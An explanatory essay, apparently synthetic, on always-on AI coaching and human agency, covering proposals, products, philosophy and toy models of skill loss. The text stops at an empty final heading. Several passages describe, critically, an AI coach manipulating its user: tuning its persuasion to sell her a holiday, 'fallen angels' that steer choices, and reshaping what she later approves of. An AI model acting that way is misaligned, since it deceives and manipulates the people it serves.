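# Continuous AI coaching of everyday behaviour and its effect on human agency

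## What continuous AI coaching is

Continuous AI coaching is guidance from an AI system that runs in the background of a person's daily life and can offer advice without being asked. It reaches people through phones, watches, earbuds and glasses, and covers everyday matters such as exercise, sleep, shopping, bills and what to say to a relative. Researchers disagree about its effects on users, particularly whether they keep acting on their own values and whether they remain able to do what the coach does for them.

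In a hypothetical case, Nadia is on the bus home, wearing an earpiece. Her brother has just cancelled a visit to their mother for the second time in a month, and Nadia has typed him an angry message. Before she sends it, her AI coach tells her through the earpiece that she slept badly and may regret the message tomorrow, and it offers a calmer wording. She did not ask for advice, but she sends the calmer version. The other passengers hear nothing, and her brother never learns that an AI helped write the message.

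This is continuous coaching because the coach is always on, it starts the exchange, other people or Nadia herself may not notice it, and somebody has set its goals. All four features come in degrees.

A fitness coach that runs only during workouts is on for perhaps an hour a day, while Nadia's coach runs from breakfast to bedtime. It has to run all day because nobody can predict when she will be about to quarrel with her brother. As a result, it also monitors much of her life when nothing is going wrong.

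The main difference between a coach and an ordinary chatbot is that the coach starts the exchange. To get the same help from a chatbot, Nadia would have had to suspect that the message was a mistake, stop, open the app, paste in the text and ask. By then she would already have done much of the work of catching the mistake herself. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the chatbot to an angel in the pocket, which does nothing until its owner calls on it, and the coach to an angel on the shoulder. Some tools fall between the two, such as a reminder that Nadia scheduled herself or a summary that arrives every morning.

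Influence is hidden when the person influenced does not notice it or does not notice how it works. Nadia's brother does not know about the coach, so any influence it has on him is hidden. Nadia hears the coach, but she may not know why it spoke today and not yesterday, or why it suggested one wording and not a blunter one, so much of how it influences her can still be hidden.

A system that flags an angry message also needs a goal, some standard by which a different message would be better. Nadia may have set that goal herself, by telling the coach in January that she wanted fewer fights with her brother, or the manufacturer may have set it as a default. It may also come from a third party with an interest in how she behaves, such as an employer or health plan. In *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini*, Google pitched its coach to both of these groups as well as to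 the people who would wear the device.

No single feature is troubling by itself. A smoke alarm is always on and starts the exchange, but everyone in the building hears it and agrees on what it is for. Nadia's coach is different because it scores high on all four features at once, and on a subject where reasonable people disagree about the right outcome, such as whether her brother deserved the angry message.

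### How such a system would work

Forethought calls its version of Nadia's coach a "guardian angel". It would run on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and would work in three stages.

The system first gathers context: recent keystrokes and chats, changes to documents, the recipient of a message and the user's history with them, how busy the user's calendar is, and commitments the user made earlier. Forethought wants this material to stay on the user's device where possible. For Nadia, the context would include her draft, the fact that it is going to her brother, the record of their past quarrels and her resolution from January. A watch could add data on how she slept.

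Detectors then go through this material. They are classifiers, programs that sort their input into categories, and Forethought proposes two families of them. Risk detectors look for common pitfalls in what the user is about to do, whether ethical, reputational, legal, financial, interpersonal or privacy-related. Other detectors look for signs of a "hot state", meaning fatigue, hurry or a loss of emotional balance that makes this a bad moment to decide anything. The separation matters because it helps the coach distinguish a slip from a considered opinion. If Nadia had written the same harsh words after a week of calm thought, the interpersonal detector would still fire but the hot-state detector would not, and the words might be exactly what she means. A coach that treated harshness alone as an error would then be correcting her opinion of her brother.

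The last stage is a graded response. Depending on how serious the problem looks, the system may:

- do nothing;
- show a faint visual cue that the user can expand or ignore;
- ask a gentle question;
- give an explicit warning with its analysis;
- alert a trusted outside person, if the user has allowed that.

The user can also ask for alternatives, such as a rewrite, a delay or a second opinion from someone else, and can argue with the system if the alternatives miss the point. Nadia's earpiece has no screen, so her ladder has no faint cue, and almost anything the coach does beyond staying silent interrupts her.

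The coach aims for what Forethought calls "endorsement later, not momentary impulse". Endorsement here means a person's approval, on later reflection, of a choice or of the influence that led to it. The coach has to act before the person can give that approval, so it must predict it, and it has little data for doing so. In a companion sketch about content feeds, Forethought concedes that people may struggle to know what they want, and that a good system might need data on long-term preferences that only a good system could collect. A coach advising someone on a message to a brother faces the same difficulty.

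A coach may also interrupt people needlessly because the mistakes it watches for are rare. Suppose that Nadia sends 50 messages a day and regrets one a week, and that the coach's detectors catch every regrettable message but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 350 messages a week, the coach would catch the one she would regret and interrupt her about seven times for no reason. Real rates could be better or worse than these invented ones, but when mistakes are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. This is one reason to take seriously Forethought's warning that people won't tolerate a guardian angel unless it is highly reliable. Forethought judged in January 2026 that no part of the design was obviously out of reach, though building it would be a major software project and running it might be expensive. It suggested starting modestly with an email plug-in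 that flags a heated draft and proposes a cooling-off period.

### What people can buy in late 2026

The guardian angel is a proposal. The products now on sale each have some of its parts.

Workout Buddy, which Apple (2025) released in September 2025, is the narrowest of them. During a run or a gym session, it turns heart rate, pace, distance and past records into spoken encouragement through the wearer's headphones. The wearer has to turn the feature on and can mute it mid-workout with a swipe and a tap. It speaks unprompted and privately, but only during a workout and in support of a goal the wearer has clearly chosen.

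Google's coach for Fitbit bands and Pixel watches covers far more of the day. Google previewed it in 2025 and began its worldwide release on 19 May 2026, at $9.99 a month. New users first talk with it about their goals, routine, injuries and equipment. It then combines sleep and fitness readings with nutrition, menstrual cycle, location, weather and, for those who share them, medical records, and delivers "timely insights and nudges" without a request. Getting the timing right has proved the hard part. *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) collects forum complaints that the advice is obvious, out of date or irrelevant by the time it arrives, and an update has since let users hide the coach, according to TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*. These complaints do not show how most users feel, but they are consistent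 with the arithmetic of false alarms.

Muse and Dots are agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and both have begun to offer help before anyone requests it. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, for adults only, and *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Six weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The most common use was shopping.

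Counting set-ups gives a generous estimate of use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal figures from some weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. The roughly one million who used it without prompting it are the closest these figures come to a count of people who receive unasked help, though some of them may simply have opened the app.

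OpenAI released Dots in September 2026 to subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December opened them to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that they "find ways to help before you ask". In its examples, a Dot notices that the internet bill has risen and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. Each Dot runs on its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working between conversations (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Its profile page lists what it is monitoring.

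Wearable devices bring the coach physically closer to Nadia. Amazon's Bee, worn on the wrist or collar, captures conversations and turns them into reminders. In *Privacy concerns intensify as AI turns wearables into personal assistants* (Gibson, 2026), an analyst at the research firm GlobalData points out that smart glasses can record people without their knowledge. The coach is then more hidden than in the brother's case, because it also takes in data about the bystander. How fast such devices will spread is uncertain. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries* noted signs of slowing growth in smart glasses. But when the chipmaker Qualcomm surveyed more than 12,000 owners and would-be buyers of wearables in six markets, nearly half showed interest in an AI that learns their routines and acts on its own initiative. Qualcomm sells the chips for these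 devices, and people who express interest in a survey may not act on it. The more useful finding is that around 60 per cent of owners wanted their data to stay private or wanted to approve any sharing. *Qualcomm survey unsurprisingly finds people want AI agents on their wearables* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that the more often an agent has to ask permission, the less proactive it can be.

Unprompted advice about workouts, sleep, bills and bargains is already on the market. Among these products, unprompted advice about how to treat one's brother is still mostly an ambition, and none of their makers advertises anything like Forethought's hot-state detectors. That may soon change. Keverenge reports that OpenAI is working on Dots that answer questions privately while the user sits in a meeting. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay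 in which Zuckerberg describes an agent that will work "24/7 on your behalf to improve your relationships, health, career" and much else.

### Agency, autonomy and skill

Worries about such systems tend to conflate three things that a person might lose. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 human-computer interaction papers on AI and the self, sorts the risks in that literature into four groups, one of which is "agency/autonomy". Grouping agency with autonomy is fine for many purposes, but it would hide the disagreement over continuous AI coaching.

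Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them effectively. Autonomy is governing oneself by one's own values and reasons. A skill is a learned ability to do a particular thing well. The test of whether someone still has a skill is their unassisted performance, which is how well they do without the tool.

A person can lose skill, autonomy or agency while keeping the other two. If, after two years with the coach, Nadia can no longer find a calm sentence when she is angry, she has lost a skill. Her autonomy is intact, because she still wants peace with her brother for her own reasons. Her agency is, if anything, greater, because she gets that peace more reliably with the earpiece in, though she now depends on the device. If the coach has instead slowly taught her to value quiet over honesty because quiet users renew their subscriptions, she has lost autonomy. She still writes as well as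 ever and achieves what she sets out to achieve, but her aims are no longer her own. If the coach holds back every heated message for a day and she cannot override it, she has less agency, even though she knows what she wants to say and how to say it.

Whether the last case affects Nadia's autonomy depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers give at least three kinds of answer. On endorsement accounts, it depends on a person's attitude to her own motives. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinctive because they can want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. Gerald Dworkin based his theory of autonomy on the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. On this view, Nadia governs herself if, on reflection, she wants to be someone who cools down first. On a second kind of account, autonomy depends on responding to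 reasons. Nadia meets this test if she would have noticed and acted differently had her brother cancelled because he was in hospital, or had he deserved her anger. If she takes whatever wording the coach offers, she fails the test even if she approves of the habit. Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar brought together in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), hold that autonomy depends on a person's social relations, including whether others treat her as entitled to speak for herself. On these accounts, it matters who controls the coach and whether Nadia is free to refuse it, and on some of them the day-long hold would reduce her autonomy as well as her agency.

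These differences underlie three positions on continuous coaching. The first is that it erodes agency, because people who receive an answer before they have framed the question gradually stop forming their own aims and judgements. The second is that it extends agency, because it helps people do what they would want on reflection but often fail to do. The third is that its effect on agency depends on how the coach guides people. For example, the coach in Nadia's earpiece could teach her to handle her temper or keep handling it for her.

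## The case that constant guidance erodes agency

Louis Rosenberg, an AI researcher and early developer of augmented reality, argues that people misjudge AI coaches because they think of them as tools. In an essay for VentureBeat, he distinguishes tools from what he calls mental prosthetics. A tool takes in human effort and amplifies it, as a bicycle does while the rider picks the road. A prosthetic such as an AI earpiece takes in what the wearer does and says, but its output feeds back into the wearer's thinking and so affects what they do next.

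Nadia's coach could run this loop by observing her, advising her as it did on the bus, measuring her reaction and adjusting. Her reaction may be to send the calm version, edit it or ignore it. If she brushed off a remark about sleep last week but softened when the coach mentioned her mother, the coach can open with her mother this week. After a few hundred rounds, it has a detailed record of what moves Nadia and at what time of day.

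A good teacher does much the same, so the loop is not harmful in itself, but Rosenberg worries that it would work equally well for any goal. If someone gives the coach an "influence objective", such as selling Nadia a holiday, it will use the same process to find wording that overcomes her reluctance. Conversation suits this better than advertising does. As Rosenberg notes in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), salespeople persuade best by earning a customer's trust and drawing out her reservations, and Nadia would tell the coach her reservations herself. After months of useful reminders, she might not notice when it began selling to her. She also could not easily give it up, since Rosenberg expects people without such devices to be at a "cognitive disadvantage".

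This is a forecast, and Rosenberg does not measure how much such a loop would influence anyone. His distinction between tools and prosthetics is also unclear, since a navigation app also tracks its user and responds, yet most people would call it a tool. Karen Yeung, in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), used such an app as her example of a new way of steering people's behaviour.

Yeung, a legal scholar, defines a nudge as a change in how options appear that shifts choices without forbidding any or changing prices much. Putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake in a cafeteria is a nudge. Yeung also counts a speed hump as a nudge, because a driver who can stand the jolt may still take it fast, but it slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. Google Maps does not compel the driver either, but when she ignores a turn, it uses live traffic data to calculate a new route from the car's current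 position. Yeung calls guidance of this kind a hypernudge. The person's behaviour and patterns across all the other users continually update the guidance, while the company keeps the data and can reuse it for other purposes.

Refusing advice therefore does not remove Nadia from the feedback loop. If she deletes the calm wording, the system uses her deletion, along with those of other people quarrelling with a brother, as data for its next attempt.

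Nadia agreed to all this when she set up the coach, but Yeung doubts that such agreement means much. She cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy would take a person 244 hours a year, and companies often find uses for data that nobody foresaw when the user clicked "accept". Many of the harms are also cumulative, so someone who finds each deal acceptable on its own can still misjudge the total harm.

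### Small delegations that add up

In *Re-engineering Humanity* (2018), the law professor Frischmann and the philosopher Selinger apply that last point to everyday life as a whole. They borrow the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture and each gains by adding one more sheep, until together they ruin the grass. Frischmann and Selinger fear that "trillions of perfectly rational choices" could lead people in the same way to a life run by other people's technology. This could happen without anyone wanting that life, if people kept accepting the next convenience.

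Many of these conveniences are forms of outsourcing, or handing a task to someone or something else. According to Frischmann and Selinger, a person who outsources a task puts in less effort, controls less of what happens, deserves less blame or credit for it, understands less of how it works and feels less involved. Once outsourcing becomes a habit, she also comes to depend on the help. Suppose Nadia's brother writes back to thank her for being so patient. The patience came from the earpiece, so she may find his thanks awkward to accept. Frischmann and Selinger discuss an early product of this sort, an email app called Crystal, which built a personality profile of each recipient from online posts and recommended how to write to them.

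Outsourcing also tends to spread from one task to others. Max Pfeiffer, a researcher in Hanover, steered students left and right around a park by sending electric current into a thigh muscle. He hoped to free walkers from staring at maps on their phones, but most of his volunteers wanted to use the freed attention to check email. Frischmann and Selinger ask where this would stop, since if walking is effort worth saving, so are chewing and smiling, and any reason for delegating one task is also a reason for delegating the next.

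Richard Thaler, the economist who popularised nudges with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, dismisses slippery-slope arguments as "slope-mongering" and would judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger agree that many of these arguments are bad, but they think a good one names the mechanism that leads people from one step to the next. In the case of GPS, the mechanism is habituation. Drivers who accepted live navigation got used to a device that always knew where they were, which made it easier to sell them apps that show their location to friends. Companies would probably have had a much harder time selling those apps if they had come before live navigation.

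The comparison with the commons fits Nadia imperfectly, though. Herders' individually sensible choices can add up to ruin because each extra sheep eats grass that the other herders need, whereas most of the harm from Nadia's delegating falls on Nadia. Choices that each seem to leave her better off can add up to a loss only if she overlooks something each time, most plausibly the value of practice. Writing one difficult message herself would improve her skill so little that she is right to ignore the benefit, but over five thousand messages she misses all the improvement that practice would have brought.

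A defender of the coach might deny that Nadia has handed anything over. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that when a man with Alzheimer's disease uses a notebook as readily as other people use memory, the notebook is literally part of his mind. By similar reasoning, the coach might be part of Nadia's. Frischmann and Selinger accept the theory for the sake of argument but reply that it leaves out control. A phone's design, unlike the notebook's, gives others access, so if the phone is part of its owner's mind, a company has some control over that part.

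### The Whispering Earring

The arguments so far depend heavily on the suspicion that a coach will serve somebody else's interests. Scott Alexander (2012) set that suspicion aside in a short story now known as "The Whispering Earring", first published as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*.

When someone first puts the earring on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If she keeps it on, it never repeats that suggestion and starts advising her on her decisions. It has no goal of its own and recommends what will make her happiest, and its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself. At first it speaks only about major decisions. As it gets to know her, it also advises her on bedtime and breakfast, and eventually on single muscle movements, in a language of hisses and clicks that she obeys by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with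 large and happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, a part of the brain central to reasoning, has wasted away. A visiting sage questions the earring for two hours, then takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest treasure vault.

The essay *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* gives the story's usual moral as a warning that people should not give up their agency to an optimiser that seems kind, because it will leave them hollow even if it makes them rich and happy. The essay then argues against this moral.

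The story is a hard case because the usual objections to constant guidance don't apply. The advice is never wrong, nobody else profits from it, and the records of 274 wearers include no one who regretted following it. The earring would seem to pass Forethought's test of later endorsement. Anyone who still thinks the wearers have lost something has to name something other than good outcomes. The most likely answer is that they have stopped deciding. They once weighed reasons, but by the end the earring weighs them and the wearers respond to clicks. If autonomy consists in responding to reasons, they have lost it, however well their lives go.

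In the records, however, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it, and every long-term wearer disobeyed its first piece of advice, which was to take it off. Taken literally, this means that every long-term wearer came to regret keeping it on. If so, an endorsement theory can explain what went wrong after all, although the story never describes any such regret.

Readers disagreed about the story from the first day. One commented that it hardly mattered who was living such a good life, as long as somebody was. Alexander replied by asking whether that reader would swallow a parasite that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived a similar but better life. Another reader complained that the wasted brains made the choice too easy, since nobody who knew about them would put the earring on. That criticism is fair, because without the brain damage readers would have to decide whether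 a healthy person who never decides anything has lost something, which is much closer to the question that Nadia's coach raises. The story can only test whether good outcomes are all that readers want from guidance, and it isn't evidence of what real guidance does to people.

### How good advice could weaken judgement

The most plausible real-world mechanism is that delegation reinforces itself. When Nadia follows a suggestion and it works, she learns that the coach is reliable. She may also conclude that working out her own reply was hardly worth the trouble. Both make her more willing to accept the next suggestion. She then gets less practice, so her own ideas compare less well with the coach's, and relying on it becomes even more reasonable.

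Good advice drives this loop, because an excellent coach rarely gives Nadia a reason to think for herself, as an annoying, clumsy one would. Meanwhile, she is losing the judgement she would need to spot the occasional suggestion that is wrong for her. The argument is weakest where it assumes that trusting the coach more will make her trust herself less, which does not always happen. Chess players, for example, keep playing even though they know that a program plays better than they do.

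In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of a similar process, which they call "autonomy surrender". They argue that each exchange with an AI system shifts a little of the decision-making from the person to the system, and that the person notices the convenience but not the shift. These losses build up to a "surrender threshold", beyond which she finds it hard to take the task back. She doubts her own judgement, copes badly with uncertainty and, in the worst case, cannot do the task at all.

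The end state is "preference inversion", in which Nadia prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and denies or discounts the loss. All three conditions must hold. If she can still write her own difficult messages, or knows that she cannot and thinks the trade is worthwhile, on this theory she is delegating sensibly. The theory is therefore more careful than a general complaint about dependence.

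Anyone making this case also has to explain why AI should be different from older aids. People have had similar fears at least since Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would make its users forgetful. Margondai and colleagues give three reasons. Calculators took over arithmetic, while AI can take over judgement. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them, which no one did with calculators. And a personalised system builds up a model of its user while the user gets less practice.

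All this is theory, and Margondai and colleagues say it needs testing. They have not measured a surrender threshold in anyone. They propose following matched groups, with and without AI assistance, and testing everyone at intervals without help. If each person's unassisted performance falls in a straight line as delegation accumulates, there is no threshold, but if it holds up for a long time and then drops sharply, there probably is one. Researchers have measured skill losses in drivers and doctors, for example, but those losses do not show whether a threshold exists.

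### A toy model of practice

Some invented numbers show what each of these patterns would require. Let S be Nadia's skill at writing a calm message when she is angry, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let u be the share of such messages that she writes without help. Each week, practice adds 0.05 × u × (100 − S) to her skill, so she gains more when she does more alone and when she has more left to learn. Disuse takes away 0.02 × (1 − u) × S. Her skill settles where the gain equals the loss:

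S = 5u / (0.02 + 0.03u)

| Share written without help (u) | Skill after one year, starting at 100 | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 71 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 22 |

Nadia loses 29 points in the long run if she gives half of her messages to the coach, and almost 50 more if she gives it nine-tenths. With these rates, the loss is steep only when she uses the coach nearly all the time, which is somewhat reassuring about occasional help but much less so about a coach that runs all day. The decline would also be easy to miss, because even when she writes only one message in ten herself, she loses less than 2 points in the first week.

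The model assumes that Nadia learns nothing from the wordings she accepts, and that every message she writes alone is equally good practice. It also assumes that lost skill comes back easily. If she stopped using the coach when her skill had fallen to 22, it would return to 90 in about 40 weeks.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that u stays fixed, since the delegation loop implies that Nadia will do less for herself as her skill falls. Suppose that u equals S/100, so that at a skill of 60 she writes 60 per cent of the messages herself. Her skill then returns to 100 from any starting point above zero, so the loop does no lasting harm. Now suppose that she gets discouraged more easily and u equals (S/100)², so that at a skill of 60 she writes only 36 per cent. She then recovers fully if her skill is above about 67, but if it is lower, it keeps falling towards zero. If she started at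 100 and the coach wrote nine out of ten messages, her skill would fall below that threshold in about 24 weeks.

Discouragement alone could therefore produce a threshold like the one Margondai and colleagues propose. Whether it does depends on how strongly people react to their own decline, which we cannot learn from invented rates.

### Friends and customs steer people too

Without the coach, other people and custom would still influence Nadia's decisions. Her friends calm her down, her mother makes her feel guilty, and she has learned from custom how a sister should speak to a brother. Yeung acknowledges that people always choose from a limited set of options, which other people's actions affect. If these influences leave Nadia's agency intact, adding a coach might seem harmless.

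Critics reply that the coach reaches more people than a friend does, has more information about them and adjusts faster. A friend advises a handful of people, but a single hypernudge can reach millions at once, which is one reason Yeung finds it much more troubling than a speed hump. Besides what Nadia would tell a friend, the coach may have her deleted drafts, her sleep record and her location. It can also try a new approach with its next message, while a friend who misjudges her may find out the next time they meet, and a custom can take a generation to change.

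Of these differences, scale matters least to Nadia herself, because the number of other people a coach advises does not change how much control she has over her own life. It matters more for customs, because if millions of families began to handle quarrels the way one company's software recommends, a custom would have changed without the families ever debating it. The coach's knowledge and speed do affect Nadia directly, since they help it find the approach she is least likely to resist. But they show only that the coach has more power over her than a friend has, and a friend with a perfect memory and endless patience might use such power very well.

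Influence between friends is also mutual. Nadia can change her friend's mind, give advice in return or stop speaking to her for a month. The coach's maker learns a great deal about Nadia, who learns very little about the maker.

The comparison with friends does not answer the argument from practice, because a friend who told Nadia what to say all day would leave her just as unpractised as the coach would. Friends seldom do this, if only because they have their own lives to attend to.

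## The case that guidance extends agency

Defenders of coaching start from how Nadia decides without it. On the bus, she was about to send a message that worked against her own wish for peace with her brother. They argue that she had little agency at that moment and that the coach gave her more.

Forethought makes the general version of this argument. It sees a persistent gap between how well people decide and how well they could. People often know less than they could, because learning takes effort and attention is limited. They miss parts of the situation because collecting the facts takes too much work. And under pressure, they make choices that don't match the values they hold on reflection. As a result, people do things like sign contracts without reading the fine print. Forethought thinks technology could, in principle, close every part of this gap.

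For people who lack facts, Forethought sketches a briefing tool that sets out the main considerations in a decision, as a good chief of staff would. For people who have lost perspective on their own thinking, it sketches a Socratic coach that lets the user do most of the talking and helps her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. A guardian angel would pick whichever suited the moment. Nadia's coach might have reminded her that her brother started night shifts this month, or asked what she hoped he would do after reading the message. Either way, she would still have written the message herself. Forethought often prefers this kind of help because it thinks that handing over decisions entirely could, if taken too far, gradually disempower humanity.

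The gain could be large even if the coach is far from perfect. Suppose Nadia later stands by 60 of every 100 messages she writes alone when angry, and would stand by 80 of every 100 the coach writes. If she accepts every suggestion, she is 20 messages better off. Now suppose she reads the suggestions critically. She replaces 10 of the 20 bad ones with messages she stands by, but also 5 good ones with messages she regrets, so she ends up with 85. On these invented numbers, her own judgement adds only 5 messages to what the coach achieves, so she could lose that judgement and, with the coach, still do much better than she did at the start. Critics care about how many messages in 100 she would stand by if she then lost the coach, which might be well below 60.

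Forethought also warns that its tools have close relatives, which it calls "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people's choices. A fallen angel could use the same sensors as a guardian angel and speak in the same voice at the same moment, but only the guardian angel aims at what Nadia will approve of later.

Nadia's later approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a coach that talks to her every day can also change what she approves of. If it slowly persuaded her that all conflict is childish, she would later approve of every message it had softened. Her judgment is more reliable if she reaches it somewhat independently of the coach, for instance after a month without the earpiece.

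### Choice engines

The case for guidance is easiest to check in shopping, where people often agree on what a better outcome is. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), Cass Sunstein argues that AI "choice engines" could help people avoid what economists call internalities, the harms people do to their future selves.

Suppose Nadia needs a fridge and wants to spend as little as possible. One model costs $600 and uses $90 of electricity a year, and another costs $700 and uses $60. Over ten years, the first costs her $1,500 and the second $1,300, but in the shop she mostly notices the purchase price. A choice engine would work out the totals for her and so help her spend less, as she wanted.

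Sunstein wants these engines to leave people a lot of freedom, because different people care about different things. If Nadia expects to move in two years and leave the fridge behind, the first model is cheaper after all, at $780 against $820. An engine that had data about the move could show her this, whereas a ban on inefficient fridges would cost her $40. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit people's biases, and that AI may have biases of its own.

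The fridge is an easy case because the engine minimises the same number that Nadia wants to minimise. Her quarrel with her brother has no such number, so a defender has to explain why the coach's suggestion should count as Nadia's own decision. One way is to deny that the coach is separate from her.

### Otto's notebook

According to the extended mind thesis, some of a person's thinking can take place outside her head. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with Tetris, a video game in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination and about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would probably call the turning part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers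 see no good reason to treat turning it on a screen differently.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook in place of his memory. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, so he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, so Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it before he looked it up. In their view, if he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have believed that instead.

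They do not count every handy object as part of a mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes their four conditions, which Otto's notebook meets:

- he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant;
- he can get at the information without difficulty;
- he automatically endorses what he finds there;
- he endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

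In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark later restated the list without the fourth condition. Even the shorter list excluded searching Google on a phone, because the information has to be about as trustworthy to the user as a clear memory.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applied the idea of the extended mind to current AI systems. As *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises his view, an AI system can in principle be part of an extended mind, but people need "extended cognitive hygiene". These are critical habits that ensure the delegated thinking improves the rest of the mind rather than degrading it.

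If this is right, it weakens one of the critics' main measures of skill, unassisted performance, because nobody would judge Otto's knowledge of New York by taking his notebook away. Critics might answer that Nadia's real abilities are the ones she always has with her. Clark and Chalmers reply that a resource need only be reliably available, and that even the brain loses some of its capacities during sleep, intoxication and strong emotion. On the bus, for example, Nadia had lost her patience but her earpiece was still working.

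Her coach easily meets the first two conditions, but the third creates a dilemma. If Nadia accepts the coach's suggestions automatically, it qualifies as part of her mind, but that is also when she is easiest to mislead. If she checks them, as Clark's hygiene seems to require, the coach is only an adviser. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that a language model people use well is "consulted, not extended", on the grounds that automatic endorsement is the main way teams of people and AI fail.

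The third condition may be too strict, though. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* imagines Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always right. It would be odd to say that his memory is not part of his mind just because he doubts it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes some later theorists who drop the requirement that a tool do the same job as a part of the brain. For them, it can be enough that the tool complements the brain and that the thinking would be different without it. A coach could meet that standard even if Nadia constantly disputed its advice.

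The fourth condition separates two things the coach does. When the coach reminds Nadia of her January resolution, it works like Otto's notebook, because she put the resolution there. But the calmer wording was not hers until she heard it. Feng and Liu, in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era*, observe that traditional accounts of external memory require people to record its contents intentionally, and that personalised AI changes this relationship. A defender could follow Clark and drop the fourth condition, but then anything a trusted, always-available device told Nadia could count as her own belief, even an advertisement.

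The coach's maker can also change it overnight. Frischmann and Selinger's objection about control becomes more serious if the extended mind thesis is true. A stranger who secretly changed 53rd Street to 51st in Otto's notebook would then be changing what Otto believes. Likewise, an update that made Nadia's coach favour one travel company would alter part of her mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if such a system only supports a person's thinking from outside, anyone who disrupts it needs a justification in proportion to what that person loses.

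Losing the system altogether could be worse. In *Quiet, My Exoself* (The Technium, 2026), the writer Kevin Kelly predicts that people will "feel amputated" when their always-on AI is off, and that some will lose it because the company behind it has closed. According to New Scientist, Clark also worries that power cuts or cyberattacks could make these services unavailable, and he accepts that "offloading begets offloading".

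The extended mind thesis therefore doesn't settle the dispute about agency. A compulsion to gamble is inside a person's head and still works against her, so a coach could be part of Nadia's mind and still work against her too. But under this thesis, critics have to object to who put the content in the device and who can change it, not merely to the fact that some of her thinking happens there.

### A coach that imitates its user

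The writer Gwern Branwen tries to deal with both problems in *Guardian Angels* (2025), which proposes a language model that learns to imitate one person's values, preferences and personality. The proposal shares a name with Forethought's sketch but describes a different system.

Gwern came to the idea partly through a great-aunt who had stopped handling her own phone calls. There were so many scams that she no longer trusted herself to spot them, so her daughter screened every call. Gwern expects to be in the same position within a few years, as AI makes deception easier, but does not trust ordinary chatbots to do the daughter's job because they serve the companies that own them.

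The model would first train on its user's emails, chat logs and past sessions. When it could not confidently predict what she would want, it would prompt her for an answer and train on it, so that she would not have to answer the same question again. Gwern thinks the model would learn more from well-chosen questions than from recordings of daily life, most of which is predictable. The questions should eventually dwindle to a few hard ones a day. The user would decide what was worth doing, and the model would do most of the remaining work.

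Gwern sets three principles for such a system. It must amplify the user rather than replace her, it may steer her only in ways that derive from her, and it must help her develop her own ideals. Gwern also treats engagement as a drawback, because each time the user has to step in, the model has either lacked an answer it should have had or failed to do some piece of work.

If a model really had Nadia's values, its calmer wording might be what she would have written herself on a better day, and it would be much easier to call the message hers. But her values conflict. She wants peace with her brother, and she also wants him to understand for once how angry she is. Both wishes are her own, so the model can't choose between them by imitating her. If it waits until she is calm to ask, it has already favoured her calmer side.

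A model that copied Nadia faithfully would also copy her faults. If she tends to assume the worst about her brother, the model will reproduce that tendency and find evidence against him faster than she could. Gwern wants the model's work to be better than the user's own, but a model can't learn what counts as better from imitation alone. The third principle allows for Nadia to change, which is hard to combine with training on everything she has written.

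The proposal also differs greatly from the products people can buy. Gwern's target price in mid-2026 was more than $1,000 a month, and the first step was a prototype trained on Gwern's unusually large archive of writing.

### Whether the earring's wearer survives

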